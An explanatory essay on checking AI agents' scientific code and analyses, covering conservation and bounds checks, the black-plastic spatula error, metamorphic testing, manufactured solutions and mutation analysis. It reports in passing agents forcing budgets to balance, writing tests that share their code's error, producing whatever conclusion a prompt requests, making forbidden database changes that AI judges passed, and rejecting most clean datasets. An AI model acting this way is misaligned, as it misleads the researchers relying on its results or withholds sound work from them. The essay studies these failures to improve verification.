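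Energy provides a similar test. A pendulum without friction keeps the same total energy as it swings. The simplest way to simulate it is to update its position and speed in small steps, using the values from the start of each step. With 63 steps per swing, this method increases the energy of a gently swinging pendulum by about 87% in one swing. An agent that plots only the first few steps might miss the error, but checking the total energy would reveal it immediately.

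A better method keeps the energy nearly constant. If the agent then enters a length of 4 metres instead of 1, the simulated pendulum conserves energy just as well, but each swing takes twice as long as it should.

Some AI weather models don't guarantee conservation. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, learned from decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state, and nothing in its design requires the total mass of air or water to balance between steps. A small imbalance may hardly affect a forecast for next week, but in a climate simulation, a gain of 0.01% a day would add up to about 44% over ten years. Developers can add a step that rescales each forecast to restore the correct total. The budget then always balances, as it does for the lake with calculated evaporation, so the balance is no longer evidence that the forecast is right.

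### Agents that rely on general checks

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) shows how often agents submit wrong engineering code after checks like these. The study gave six language models 17 tasks involving finite element programs, which calculate how an object bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. The agents could run, test and revise their code before submitting it. The study then compared the output with that of a reference program.

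Hamdi and colleagues classified the weaknesses in the agents' own checks for the 249 completed runs in which the submitted code was wrong. Many runs had more than one weakness. The agents had relied on generic consistency checks in 70.3% of these runs, and their tests covered too few cases in 73.1%. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the code.

A loaded beam shows how general checks can miss errors. The supports must push up with the same total force as the load pushes down, whether the beam is steel or rubber. If an agent enters half the correct stiffness, the forces still balance, but the calculated bending is twice what it should be. To find this error, the agent needs a case where the correct amount of bending is known.

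The percentages are approximate because AI judges assigned the categories. Three judges agreed on the full set of labels for only 104 of the 249 runs, and GPT-6 Astra decided the rest. The figures also cover only failed runs, so they can't show how often a generic check prevented a failure.

Hamdi and colleagues also assigned coding and testing to separate agents. The tester worked from the task description and could run the program but couldn't read the source code. Only the tester could approve a submission. The best pair had an estimated 88.8% chance of getting a task right three times in a row, while no single-agent arrangement exceeded 78.8%. Some of this gain may come from the models, because the pairs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers hadn't tested as single agents.

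### Setting bounds in advance

A rough estimate can catch an error that unit and conservation checks miss. Before the analysis starts, someone estimates the lowest and highest plausible values for the result and writes them down. If the result falls outside this range, the analysis stops until someone finds the reason.

Suppose the lake covers 25 square kilometres. Depending on the climate, it might lose 0.5 to 2 metres of water a year to evaporation, or 12.5 to 50 million cubic metres over its whole area. The faulty figure of 2.5 million is far below that range, so this estimate catches the error even if the agent adjusted another term to close the budget.

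Many estimates multiply several uncertain numbers. If three numbers could each be too high or too low by a factor of 2, their product could be wrong by a factor of 8 in the worst case. If their errors are independent, they will usually cancel in part, and a factor of about 3.3 is more typical:

exp(√3 × ln 2) ≈ 3.3

The order matters because people and agents can explain away an odd result once they have seen it. An agent that has already calculated 2.5 million might decide the lake must be cold and cloudy, and widen the range to fit. To prevent this, a researcher or a separate agent can save the range and the reasons for it in a file that the analysing agent can't change. A short program can then compare the result with the range.

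### The black-plastic error

In 2024 a simple multiplication error helped persuade many people to throw away their kitchen utensils. Researchers from the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future and a university in Amsterdam had tested black plastic products for flame retardants, which manufacturers add to electronics and which can end up in other goods through recycling. They found high levels in 17 of the 203 products they screened, according to Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists*.

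They also estimated how much of one flame retardant, BDE-209, a person might take in from contaminated utensils. They got 34,700 nanograms a day and compared this with a reference dose from the US Environmental Protection Agency of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. For an adult who weighs 60 kg, the calculation should have been:

60 kg × 7,000 ng per kg per day = 420,000 ng per day

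The paper gave 42,000. The estimated intake therefore seemed to be 83% of the reference dose, when it was really about 8%.

Both numbers would have passed a unit check, because kilograms cancel and leave nanograms per day either way. A rough estimate would have caught the mistake. If adults weigh between 40 and 150 kg, the reference dose has to be between 280,000 and 1,050,000 nanograms a day. Dividing 42,000 by 7,000 also exposes the error, because it gives a body weight of 6 kg, about the weight of a baby.

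Joe Schwarcz, director of McGill University's Office for Science and Society, found the error after many readers had asked whether they should throw out their black plastic utensils. In *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*, he compared the estimated intake with the dose considered safe and redid the multiplication. He concluded that the risk wasn't high enough to make him throw a utensil away, but that flame retardants shouldn't be in such products.

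The researchers apologized and corrected the number. In *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) replaced the statement that the intake "would approach" the reference dose with one putting it an order of magnitude lower. They wrote that the error didn't affect the paper's overall conclusion, and Megan Liu told the Los Angeles Times (2024) the same. That is reasonable for the chemical measurements, which didn't depend on the multiplication. But the comparison with the reference dose was the part that suggested how dangerous the utensils might be, and it changed by a factor of ten.

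The intake estimate was wrong as well. In a second correction, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025), in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, explained that they had misinterpreted a formula from an earlier study of utensils in hot oil. The new calculation was:

0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117 ≈ 7,900 ng per day

The second number is the concentration in the plastic, in nanograms per gram, and the third is the share that passes into the oil. By dimensional analysis, the 0.27 must be in grams per day for the result to be in nanograms per day.

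The corrected intake is about 2% of the reference dose. The original figure was 4.4 times the corrected one, and the first correction did not fix it. A rough estimate might well have missed the error. Intake depends on the utensil, the temperature of the oil and how often the person cooks, so a careful range could easily extend a factor of ten in each direction. Checking the figure meant going back to the earlier study to see how its formula worked.

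### Can language models judge whether a result is plausible?

The black-plastic error also led people to ask whether AI could find such mistakes. USAf's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) quotes a report in *Nature* that an AI model could have spotted this one in seconds. That test was favourable because people already knew the paper contained an error. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, points out that it is much easier for a system to find an error it knows is there than to review a paper that may be sound.

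The Black Spatula Project, an open group named after the case, set out to measure how many errors language models can find in papers and how serious those errors are. According to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, the project had analysed about 500 papers, but that figure does not show how many of the reported errors were real.

Abram also argues that some tests overstate how well models can catch errors in physics. If researchers plant an error by flipping a sign in an equation, a model can find it by checking the algebra, without understanding the physics. A harder test would apply a formula outside the conditions where it holds and change the rest of the paper to match. The algebra would then be consistent, so the model would have to notice that the physics was wrong. Abram doesn't measure how much worse models do on the harder kind of test.

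Language models can recognize some implausible sizes. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) shows a comment by Gemini 2.5 Pro on a paper about a porous material. The model objected that the paper listed a surface area of 1,606 square centimetres per gram instead of square metres, a 10,000-fold difference. Porous materials of this kind often have hundreds or thousands of square metres of surface per gram, so the smaller value would be implausible. Someone still has to check the comment against the paper, because a model can misread a unit.

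Spotting an implausible number when asked to review a paper is different from noticing one during an analysis. Rawat and Flek asked CMBAgent to estimate how concentrated a galaxy's dark matter is towards its centre. Two of the five runs gave values below 2, which the researchers considered unphysical, and another reached the upper limit of about 30. CMBAgent flagged none of these values. In a separate task on planets, one run reported a mass on an inconsistent unit scale, again without a warning.

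These failures may not carry over to newer models, but they are a reason to have a separate program check the bounds. Such a program can stop whenever the concentration is below 2, even if the agent misses the problem.

### Small errors and real surprises

A range can only guarantee to catch errors larger than its own width. Suppose the lowest acceptable value is A, the highest is B, and a mistake multiplies the correct result by r. If the correct result lies inside the range, the mistake is certain to push it above the range only when:

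r > B/A

For the lake's evaporation, B/A is 50/12.5, or 4. A mistake that doubles the answer from 20 million to 40 million would pass. If the range runs from a tenth of the estimate to ten times it, B/A is 100, and even an error as large as the one in the black-plastic paper could pass. That error was easy to catch because people know an adult's weight much more accurately than to within a factor of ten.

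A narrower range also rejects more correct results, sometimes important ones. In the early 1980s, software that processed ozone measurements from a NASA satellite flagged very low readings over Antarctica as probable errors. The readings were real, and British scientists who had measured the ozone from the ground reported the loss in 1985. An analysis should therefore stop for inspection when a result falls outside the range, and the agent should keep the original value rather than delete or replace it. An inspector can then check the data and code for faults, and repeat the measurement with a different instrument if there is one.

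## How can an analysis be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

In software testing, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if finding the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Much scientific software has this problem, because scientists write it to find answers they don't have. A range of plausible values, like the one for the lake's evaporation, is only a weak oracle.

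Sometimes an oracle exists for only part of what needs checking. SeqMap, for example, finds the places where short DNA reads match a genome. It's easy to check that a reported match is real, but much harder to check that the program hasn't missed any.

### Where references are missing

Researchers often test a pipeline on the nearest case with a known answer, but that case may differ from the real one in an important way. Suppose an agent writes a pipeline to find inherited variants and tests it on human DNA from Genome in a Bottle. A filter that discards variants found in fewer than 20% of the reads does little harm there, because people have two copies of most chromosomes. The agent then runs the pipeline on sweet potatoes, which have six copies. A variant on one copy appears in about 17% of the reads, so the filter removes it.

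A new kind of instrument may produce results that no earlier measurement can check. Before 2015, for example, LIGO could base its planted signals only on theory.

An effect that nobody has modelled can also cause a method that worked before to fail. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by calculating where an unseen planet should be, and observers found Neptune within about a degree of that position. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet doesn't exist. Checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem, because the irregularity came from an effect of gravity that was unknown until Einstein's theory explained it in 1915.

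One of the outcomes needed to check a causal claim is always missing. A doctor can see how a patient fares with a drug or without it, but not both at the same time. A randomized trial can estimate the drug's average effect, but the result may not apply to other patients or doses.

When there is no reference answer, researchers often compare the results of several programs. *Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard* (Giannoulatou, Park and colleagues, 2014) cites a comparison of common variant-calling pipelines on DNA from 15 people. The pipelines agreed on as few as 57.4% of single-base changes and 26.8% of insertions and deletions. Some of them must have been wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A laboratory can retest the variants a pipeline reports, but not the millions of positions where the pipeline reports nothing.

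### Metamorphic testing

In the 1998 technical report *Metamorphic Testing* (posted online in 2020), T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed a way to test programs without an oracle, which is a means of telling whether an output is correct. A tester runs a program, changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. The rule for how the output must change, or stay the same, is called a metamorphic relation. Diluting the water sample tenfold was a test of this kind.

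*An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the idea with a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. A large network has too many routes to check them all. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. If the shortest route passes through C, the distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to the total.

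The same approach works for a pipeline that counts the RNA reads from each gene in treated and untreated samples and reports the gene's fold change. Fold change is the gene's activity in the treated samples divided by its activity in the untreated ones.

| Change to the input | What must happen | A fault this would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the samples in the table of counts, but not in the file of group labels | Nothing changes | The script matches samples to groups by position instead of by name |
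| Swap the labels "treated" and "untreated" | Every fold change is inverted, so 4 becomes 1/4 | The script ignores the labels and uses a list of samples typed into the code |
| Duplicate all the reads from one gene | That gene's raw count doubles and the other raw counts stay the same | The script counts some reads towards two genes |

The third relation is based on one in *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software*.

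A badly chosen change can let a faulty script pass or make a sound one fail. If someone reorders both files in the same way, a script that matches their entries by position will keep the same wrong pairs and pass. The duplication rule applies only to raw counts. If a gene has 20 of every 100 reads, duplicating them turns every 100 reads into 120, so every other gene's share falls by a sixth. Many pipelines remove duplicate reads, so they would fail this test even if they were sound.

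### Faults that obey the relation

Analysts usually report fold changes as logarithms to base 2, so that 4 becomes 2 and 1/4 becomes −2. Suppose an agent's script gives every value the wrong sign. A gene that is four times as active in the treated samples gets −2, then +2 after the labels are swapped. The sign reverses as the relation requires, so the script passes this test, and it passes the other two as well. One positive control would expose the error, because ERCC molecules with a known ratio of 4:1 would come out at −2 instead of 2.

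This happens whenever the fault and the expected change can occur in either order with the same result. Let f be the correct program, T the change to the input and S the expected change to the output. The relation is:

f(T(x)) = S(f(x))

Suppose the correct output is f(x), and a change to the input should turn it into S(f(x)). A program with a fault h that alters the correct output gives h(f(x)) before the change and h(S(f(x))) after it. The faulty program still passes the test if h(S(f(x))) = S(h(f(x))). For the label swap, faults that reverse every sign or double every value meet this condition.

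A relation that predicts a direction can catch the sign error. If the tester duplicates one gene's reads in the treated samples only, that gene's log fold change should rise by about 1, but the faulty script lowers it by 1. This is close to a positive control, since the tester has planted an effect of known size. The test would still miss a mismatched annotation, because duplicating the reads that a script assigns to a gene doubles that gene's count even if the reads came from somewhere else.

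Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, measured these blind spots in neural networks that represent a fluid as a mesh of points and predict how it flows around a cylinder. Their relations caught five of ten planted faults in one network. Reordering the points caught none, because the faults did not depend on the order. Multiplying all the predictions by a constant between 1.1 and 4 always went undetected.

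Another fault set the sideways velocity to zero. The tests caught it in all six networks when it affected between 25% and 99% of the points, but missed it in all six when it affected every point, because a field of zeros stays the same when reordered or mirrored.

The choice of relation strongly affects how well a test detects faults. In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026), the same researchers tested 12 small programs. Relations matched to the type of planted fault averaged a detection score of 0.275, compared with 0.061 for the others.

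### Faults found in scientific software

Chen and colleagues tested GNLab, a program that simulates how genes switch each other on and off. Each link in its network has a weight from −1 for strong repression to 1 for strong activation. The researchers checked ten relations on random networks and on the gene networks of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. The larger of these two gene networks had 1,306 genes and 2,981 links.

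GNLab satisfied nine of the relations but failed the rule that adding a link of weight zero must change nothing. The program converts each weight into a number K, and a smaller K means a stronger influence:

K = 2000 − 1950|w|

A link of weight 1 gets a K of 50, and a link of weight 0 gets a K of 2,000, which weakens its influence but doesn't remove it. The code followed the developer's formula, so a check against values calculated from that formula would have passed.

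Giannoulatou and colleagues tested three aligners, BWA, Bowtie and Bowtie2, with nine relations. They used simulated sets of 1,000 to 10 million reads and real sequencing data from one person. Shuffling the order of the reads changed BWA's alignments in every dataset but had no effect on the other two programs.

The researchers traced the difference to reads that fit equally well in several places. BWA chooses one of the places with a random-number generator that always starts from the same seed, so running it twice on the same file gives identical results, and an agent might conclude that the alignment is stable. But after shuffling, a read gets a different random number and may go to a different place. Bowtie and Bowtie2 avoid this by calculating a new seed from each read's name, sequence and quality scores, but raising the quality scores can then change where they place a read.

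The change in BWA's alignments also affected the number of variants found later in the analysis. Removing reads that BWA had labelled as fitting several places did not solve the problem, so the researchers had to set a stricter quality threshold to get consistent results. The relation showed that some variant calls depended on the order of the file, but it didn't show which alignment was right.

Other work supports using metamorphic testing alongside other tests. *Metamorphic Testing for Quality Assurance of Protein Function Prediction Tools* (2019) reports that an earlier study of the aligner BBMap found the method effective at identifying subtle faults compared with checking against similar programs. *Composite metamorphic relations for integration testing* (2023) combines the relations for separate programs into relations for a whole mutation-detection pipeline, because programs that work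 on their own can still fail together.

### Relations proposed by language models

A metamorphic relation is useful only if a correct program must satisfy it, and experts can get this wrong. All three aligners failed when Giannoulatou and colleagues replaced the reads with their opposite strands or made them 20 bases longer. After investigating, they decided that a correct aligner doesn't have to satisfy either relation.

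In a few fields, people can prove mathematically that a relation is valid. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) names optimization, the search for the best choice within given limits, as one of these fields. For example, relaxing a limit can never make the best possible result worse. In other fields, people usually have to propose relations from experience, and researchers now ask language models to help.

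*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 93 studies, reports that early versions of ChatGPT suggested some correct relations but also many vague or wrong ones. In one of the best results, a language model found all 44 relations that experts had identified, and 24 more, for a program that does the kind of heat and fluid flow calculations used in nuclear safety. The method used expert feedback to revise the model's instructions, so the result doesn't show what a model can do alone.

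In their fluid-flow study, Li and colleagues had three language models propose 25 relations. A panel of AI raters accepted 4, kept 2 more for rough stress tests, rejected 13 and postponed a decision on 6. In a separate trial, other AI raters judged 7 of 8 proposed relations valid. No human experts judged either set, so these results don't give a reliable estimate of how many relations were valid.

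Plausible relations can depend on unstated conditions. Mirroring a channel from top to bottom should mirror the flow, but a sound network could have failed this test on the study's original data because the cylinder was 7.2 mm off centre and the mesh was not symmetrical. The researchers then built a symmetrical channel without a cylinder, and the networks failed all 18 tests. These failures are better evidence of a fault, although the networks had not been trained on such channels.

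A valid relation can also lead to a faulty test. Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, used agents built on GPT-5.4-mini to test a simulation of a ship engine's oil cooler. Over ten sessions, the agents proposed an average of 15.8 relations per session and dropped 0.9. One relation was that the oil temperature should eventually rise if the engine works harder. An expert considered the relations sensible.

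On a simulation the researchers believed was correct, 25.9% of the tests failed, and in the worst session 47% did. In some of these failures, the output moved in the right direction but settled at a value the test didn't allow. An agent that tried to fix its code after every failed test would therefore often change code that was already right. When the researchers deliberately altered the recorded outputs, the tests caught 56% of the changes.

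You can also use metamorphic testing on the model that writes the code. *Automatic Validation of LLM Generated Code with Prompt Paraphrasing* describes rewording a programming task, having the model write a program for each version, and comparing what the programs do. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, this method flagged 70.6% of GPT-4o's wrong programs, with a false-positive rate of 6.1%. It can't catch a misunderstanding of the task that all the programs share.

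### Exact and manufactured solutions

For programs that solve equations, testers can often create a known answer. One way is to simplify the problem until it has an exact solution. Suppose an agent writes a program to calculate the steady temperature u along a rod of length 1. Both ends stay at zero, s is the heat supplied at each point, and k is how well the rod conducts heat there. The equation is:

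−(k u′)′ = s

The mark ′ means the rate of change along the rod. By the product rule, (k u′)′ = k u″ + k′u′. If the rod conducts equally well everywhere, k′ is zero and the last term disappears. A program that omits this term will therefore match every exact solution for a uniform rod but give wrong answers for one whose conductivity varies.

The method of manufactured solutions can test the missing term. The tester chooses the answer first, then works out what problem it solves:

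1. Choose a smooth temperature curve that is zero at both ends, such as u = sin(πx), where x is the position along the rod. It doesn't have to be realistic.
2. Choose a conductivity that varies, such as k = 1 + x.
3. Put both into the equation to find the heat supply that would produce this curve: s = (1 + x)π² sin(πx) − π cos(πx).
4. Run the program with this k and s, and compare the output with sin(πx).

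A quarter of the way along the rod, the answer should be 0.71. The program without the k′u′ term gives 0.64, which is 9% too low.

Even a correct program has a small error because it divides the rod into a finite number of points. With many standard methods, halving the distance between points cuts this error to about a quarter. Halving it would hardly change the 9% error, which shows that the spacing isn't the cause. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) reports that metamorphic tests have also found faults in equation solvers that checks against special known values could not find, so it can help to use both.

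A manufactured solution can fail to expose an error if the agent derives the heat supply from its own wrong equation. If the agent omits the k′u′ term from both the program and the derivation, it gets s = (1 + x)π² sin(πx), and the faulty program returns the expected curve. Someone else should derive s from the original equation. The method also doesn't show that the equation describes the real rod, which may lose heat through its sides. Smooth curves are a poor test of how the program handles sudden jumps, and the method may skip the code that reads real measurements.

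### Limiting cases and later predictions

A limiting case sets a quantity to an extreme value where the answer is obvious. GNLab's link of weight zero was one example. Another is an epidemic model in which the disease can't spread, which must produce no new infections. Like the blank water sample, this test can't detect a scaling error. A mistake that doubles the transmission rate would go unnoticed because doubling zero still gives zero.

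Researchers can also save a prediction and wait for new data, as Ganesan did with later TESS observations. This protects against tuning an analysis to results already known. But the new data may take years to arrive, and a prediction can be right for the wrong reason. Someone who finds that people with little vitamin D are more often depressed may correctly predict the same pattern in the next survey. The pattern could recur because depressed people spend less time in the sun, even if vitamin D has no effect on depression.

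### Do only experiments rule out explanations?

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that more analysis can't settle a question when nobody knows the right answer. Tests eliminate wrong versions of the software an agent writes, but an agent analysing data can keep changing the exclusions, variables and models, and each change may produce another plausible explanation. They think only experiments, with controls and replications, reliably rule out large groups of explanations.

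In one demonstration, two agents running GPT-5.2-Codex analyzed the same US health survey from 2017–2018. One was asked for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no link. The first found that symptom scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, were 0.045 points lower for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood (95% confidence interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second found a difference of +0.005 points for every 10 nmol/L (−0.050 to +0.060).

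These results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different units. Making the unit of vitamin D ten times larger must make the slope ten times larger, which is another metamorphic relation. After this conversion, the second result is +0.005 points per 10 nmol/L, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.060. That interval contains the first agent's estimate of −0.045, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule it out.

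The prompts also prescribed different methods. The first agent had to account for the survey's design and adjust for factors such as income and education, while the second had to ignore the design and adjust for little more than age and sex. The experiment shows that agents will produce the analysis they're asked for, but not how often they would disagree if both were asked to find the truth.

The argument doesn't hold for software faults. Shuffling the reads and using manufactured solutions are both further analysis, and either can show that an error comes from the code. New observations can also rule out an explanation without an experiment. Astronomers couldn't experiment on Mercury's orbit, but they searched for the second planet Le Verrier had predicted and didn't find it.

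The argument is stronger for causal claims. Both agents' scripts could pass every metamorphic test and still not show whether vitamin D affects depression. An agent can adjust for illness or time outdoors if the survey recorded them well, but it can't rule out every difference that the survey missed. A trial that randomly assigned people to vitamin D or a placebo would leave such differences to chance.

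Fa and Culjak still see a use for some further analysis. They propose that every claim from an agent should come with its best attempt to prove the claim wrong, since agents can make such attempts with little effort. For vitamin D, an agent could use the same adjustments to test for a link with something that people's current vitamin D levels can't have caused, such as military service decades earlier. A clear link would suggest that the adjustments hadn't removed all the other differences between people, though finding no link wouldn't prove that they had.

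## How many errors does a set of checks catch?

Every check described so far misses some errors. A laboratory that uses several checks together can plant faults and count how many the checks detect, then use that count to estimate how many errors still get through.

### Mutation analysis

When the planted faults are small changes to code, software testers call the method mutation analysis and each altered copy of the program a mutant. For an agent's script, it has four steps:

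1. Start with a frozen script that passes all its checks.
2. Make one small change to a copy, such as replacing a plus with a minus, deleting a line or reading the wrong column.
3. Run every check on the altered copy and record whether any of them fails.
4. Go back to the original script and repeat with a different change.

A laboratory can also leave the script alone and plant faults in the data, for example by swapping two labels or deleting some rows.

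Take the water-sample pipeline again, with its two checks: the 10-unit control must read between 9.5 and 10.5, and the blank must read below 0.1. Someone makes five changes, one at a time:

| Change | Control reads | Blank reads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the doubling | 5 | 0 | Caught |
| Leave out the background subtraction | 10.4 | 0.4 | Caught |
| Multiply by 2.06 instead of 2 | 10.3 | 0 | Missed |
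| Report every result above 50 as 50 | 10 | 0 | Missed |
| Divide by 0.5 instead of multiplying by 2 | 10 | 0 | Not a fault |

The last change never alters a result, so no check could catch it. Testers call it an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the count. The checks caught two of the four real faults, a detection rate of 50%. Including the equivalent mutant would lower the rate to 40%.

The missed faults also show how to improve the checks. A second control at 80 units would catch the script that reports every high result as 50.

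Equivalent mutants are hard to recognize in a long program, because a change may matter only for an unusual input. No general method can decide whether two programs always give the same output, but chip designers can often prove it for a particular circuit. In *Verify the Verifier*, Houngninou (2026) reports planting 564 bugs in four parts of OpenTitan, an open-source chip design. In 68 cases, the bug changed the design's behaviour and the tests ran the affected part, yet every test passed. The tests did not necessarily catch the other 496, some of which may have been equivalent or in parts that the tests never ran. Houngninou's system then used a language model to compare records of the passing tests with the chip's specification, and confirmed 41 of the 68 as violations.

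### Faults smaller than the tolerance

The check missed the multiplier of 2.06 because that error changes the control by 3%, which is within the 5% tolerance. A laboratory's detection rate would be zero if it planted only faults of this size and 100% if it planted only faults that halve the result, so a single rate for numerical code is not very informative without the size of the faults. It is more useful to plant errors of 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% and report the rate for each, as astronomers do with signals of different strengths.

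The smallest error that matters depends on how the result will be used. Suppose the legal limit for the river is 7.2 units and a sample holds 7. A 3% overestimate gives 7.21, which wrongly puts the river over the limit, so this laboratory needs a tighter tolerance.

A tolerance of zero causes a different problem. Computers round numbers, so adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 can give 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on the order. A check that requires identical digits would count a harmless change of order as a caught fault.

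### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

In 2014, René Just and colleagues tested whether mutants, which are copies of a program with small deliberate changes, can stand in for real bugs. They used 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs. For 73% of the bugs, adding a test that exposed the bug also increased the number of mutants caught, which suggests that mutants are a reasonable substitute for many real bugs. Some of the remaining bugs were mistakes in the algorithm, which small changes to code don't imitate well. Daniel Hook and Diane Kelly reported in 2009 that a small number of well-chosen tests may reveal a high share of the faults in scientific software.

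AI agents make both kinds of mistake. In one project in the collection by Li and colleagues, agents rewrote STAR, a program that aligns RNA reads. An agent wrote "greater than or equal to" where STAR has "greater than", the kind of change that testers make to create a mutant. The error affected only some cases and was nearly invisible in the output. The agents also based decisions about short reads on parts of STAR's code that run only for long reads, a misunderstanding that changing one symbol in a correct program wouldn't reproduce.

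The best faults to plant may also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the code. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that language models' coding errors resemble one another, while people's are more varied. It also reports that tests designed around the models' errors missed faults in human-written code much more often. For an AI-run analysis, this is a reason to plant errors that agents have actually made, which a laboratory can collect from its own failed runs. The collection needs updating when the model changes.

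Planted faults are probably easier to catch than the errors left in a finished analysis, because many planted faults give strange results and people tend to look for mistakes when a result surprises them. In a randomized experiment, applicants for research jobs at an international organization were almost 20% more likely to detect a coding error when it led to an unexpected result. The errors that remain are therefore more likely to give the expected answer.

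### The share of passed analyses that are wrong

Suppose a set of checks catches 30 of 40 planted faults, or 75%. With only 40 faults, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is wide, from about 60% to 86%.

A researcher who sees a pass wants to know how likely the analysis is to be faulty anyway. That also depends on how common faulty analyses are and on the false-alarm rate. If 20% of 1,000 analyses are faulty and the checks wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones, then:

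- of the 200 faulty analyses, the checks flag 150 and pass 50
- of the 800 sound analyses, the checks flag 40 and pass 760

In total, 810 analyses pass, and 50 of them are faulty, or about 6%. If b is the share of analyses that are faulty, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then:

faulty share of passes = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − a)]

The uncertainty in the detection rate carries over. At 60% detection the faulty share would be 9.5%, and at 86% it would be 3.6%.

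The share of analyses that are faulty to begin with can matter even more. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes two counts from *The Economist*. An AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 economics papers written by AI. A review of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals, using several AI models and a human reviewer, found a grave error in one in ten. The two reviews used different methods, and both could have missed errors or raised false alarms, so the true rates may differ. They still give a realistic range for the calculation, with the same checks in each row:

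| Share of analyses that are faulty | Faulty share of those that pass | Faulty share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 63% |
| 20% | 6% | 79% |
| 84% | 58% | 99% |

In the last row, most of the analyses that pass are wrong, even though the checks catch three-quarters of the faulty ones. To interpret a pass, a laboratory needs some idea of how often its agents make serious mistakes. It can estimate this by having experts examine a random sample of the agents' work.

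### Adding a second check

If two checks each miss 25% of faults and their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, of them. If they miss exactly the same faults, the pair still misses 25%.

Running both checks on the same planted faults shows how much their misses overlap. If each check misses 10 of 40 faults and the misses are independent, both should miss the same two or three faults, or about 6%. If both miss the same eight, the pair misses 20%.

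Two checks built on language models may well miss the same errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, warns that a model checking a proof would miss a flawed step if it made the same mistake as the model that proposed it. Repeating one check doesn't help if it makes the same error each time. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested a language-model judge on agents that handled requests from airline and shop customers. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. But of 11 cases in which an agent had made a forbidden change to a database, it passed 10 or 11, depending on the information it received. A stronger judge passed 6. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was expected with whether one had occurred.

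A second check also adds false alarms. If two checks each wrongly flag 5% of sound analyses, and these errors are independent, at least one check will flag nearly 10% of sound analyses (1 − 0.95²).

A strict check can wrongly hold back many more results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared two ways to confirm that a number in an AI-written paper came from the right experiment. A language model approved 102 numbers, 11 of which lacked proper support. When a fixed matching program also had to approve them, 52 numbers passed and only one lacked support. The stricter rule also held back nearly half of the properly supported numbers, which someone would then have had to check by hand.

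### Sound data that agents reject

Material with planted faults can measure only the detection rate, so researchers also need material with nothing wrong in it to measure the false-alarm rate. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of material to test eight language models on public life-science data. In 79 tasks, an agent had to decide whether a dataset was fit to use. In 102 others, it had to carry out an analysis that might contain a trap. The instructions were the same whether or not there was a problem, so the agent could not tell from them which tasks had one.

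Agents earned a perfect score in 60.8% of the data-integrity evaluations and 34.2% of the analysis evaluations. A perfect score required an appropriate response as well as detection, and the analysis tasks also required correct results and conclusions that reflected any remaining limits, so these percentages aren't detection rates.

In one trap, the fault comes from a default setting that is reasonable for other data. The agent has to find the stretches of DNA that carry H3K27me3, a chemical mark on the proteins that DNA winds around. This mark covers long stretches, but the software looks for narrow peaks by default. With that setting, it runs normally and returns a list that looks complete, but it breaks the long stretches into fragments and underestimates their total length. Catching this fault requires knowing what the mark looks like, which is more knowledge than is needed to catch most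 mutants.

The agents correctly accepted only 19 of 64 clean datasets (30%), with eight datasets given to each of the eight models. The other 45 results may include unsupported warnings as well as outright rejections, because both lost credit. If 45 out of 64 were the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, a checker that caught every fault would flag all 200 faulty analyses and about 560 sound ones. Only about a quarter of its alarms would be right, and people would probably start to ignore them.

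GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score on the data-integrity tasks but accepted only one of its eight clean datasets, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five. With eight datasets each, the 95% intervals for these acceptance rates are 2% to 47% for Astra and 31% to 86% for Opus, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Astra's results are still a reason to report detection and false alarms separately.

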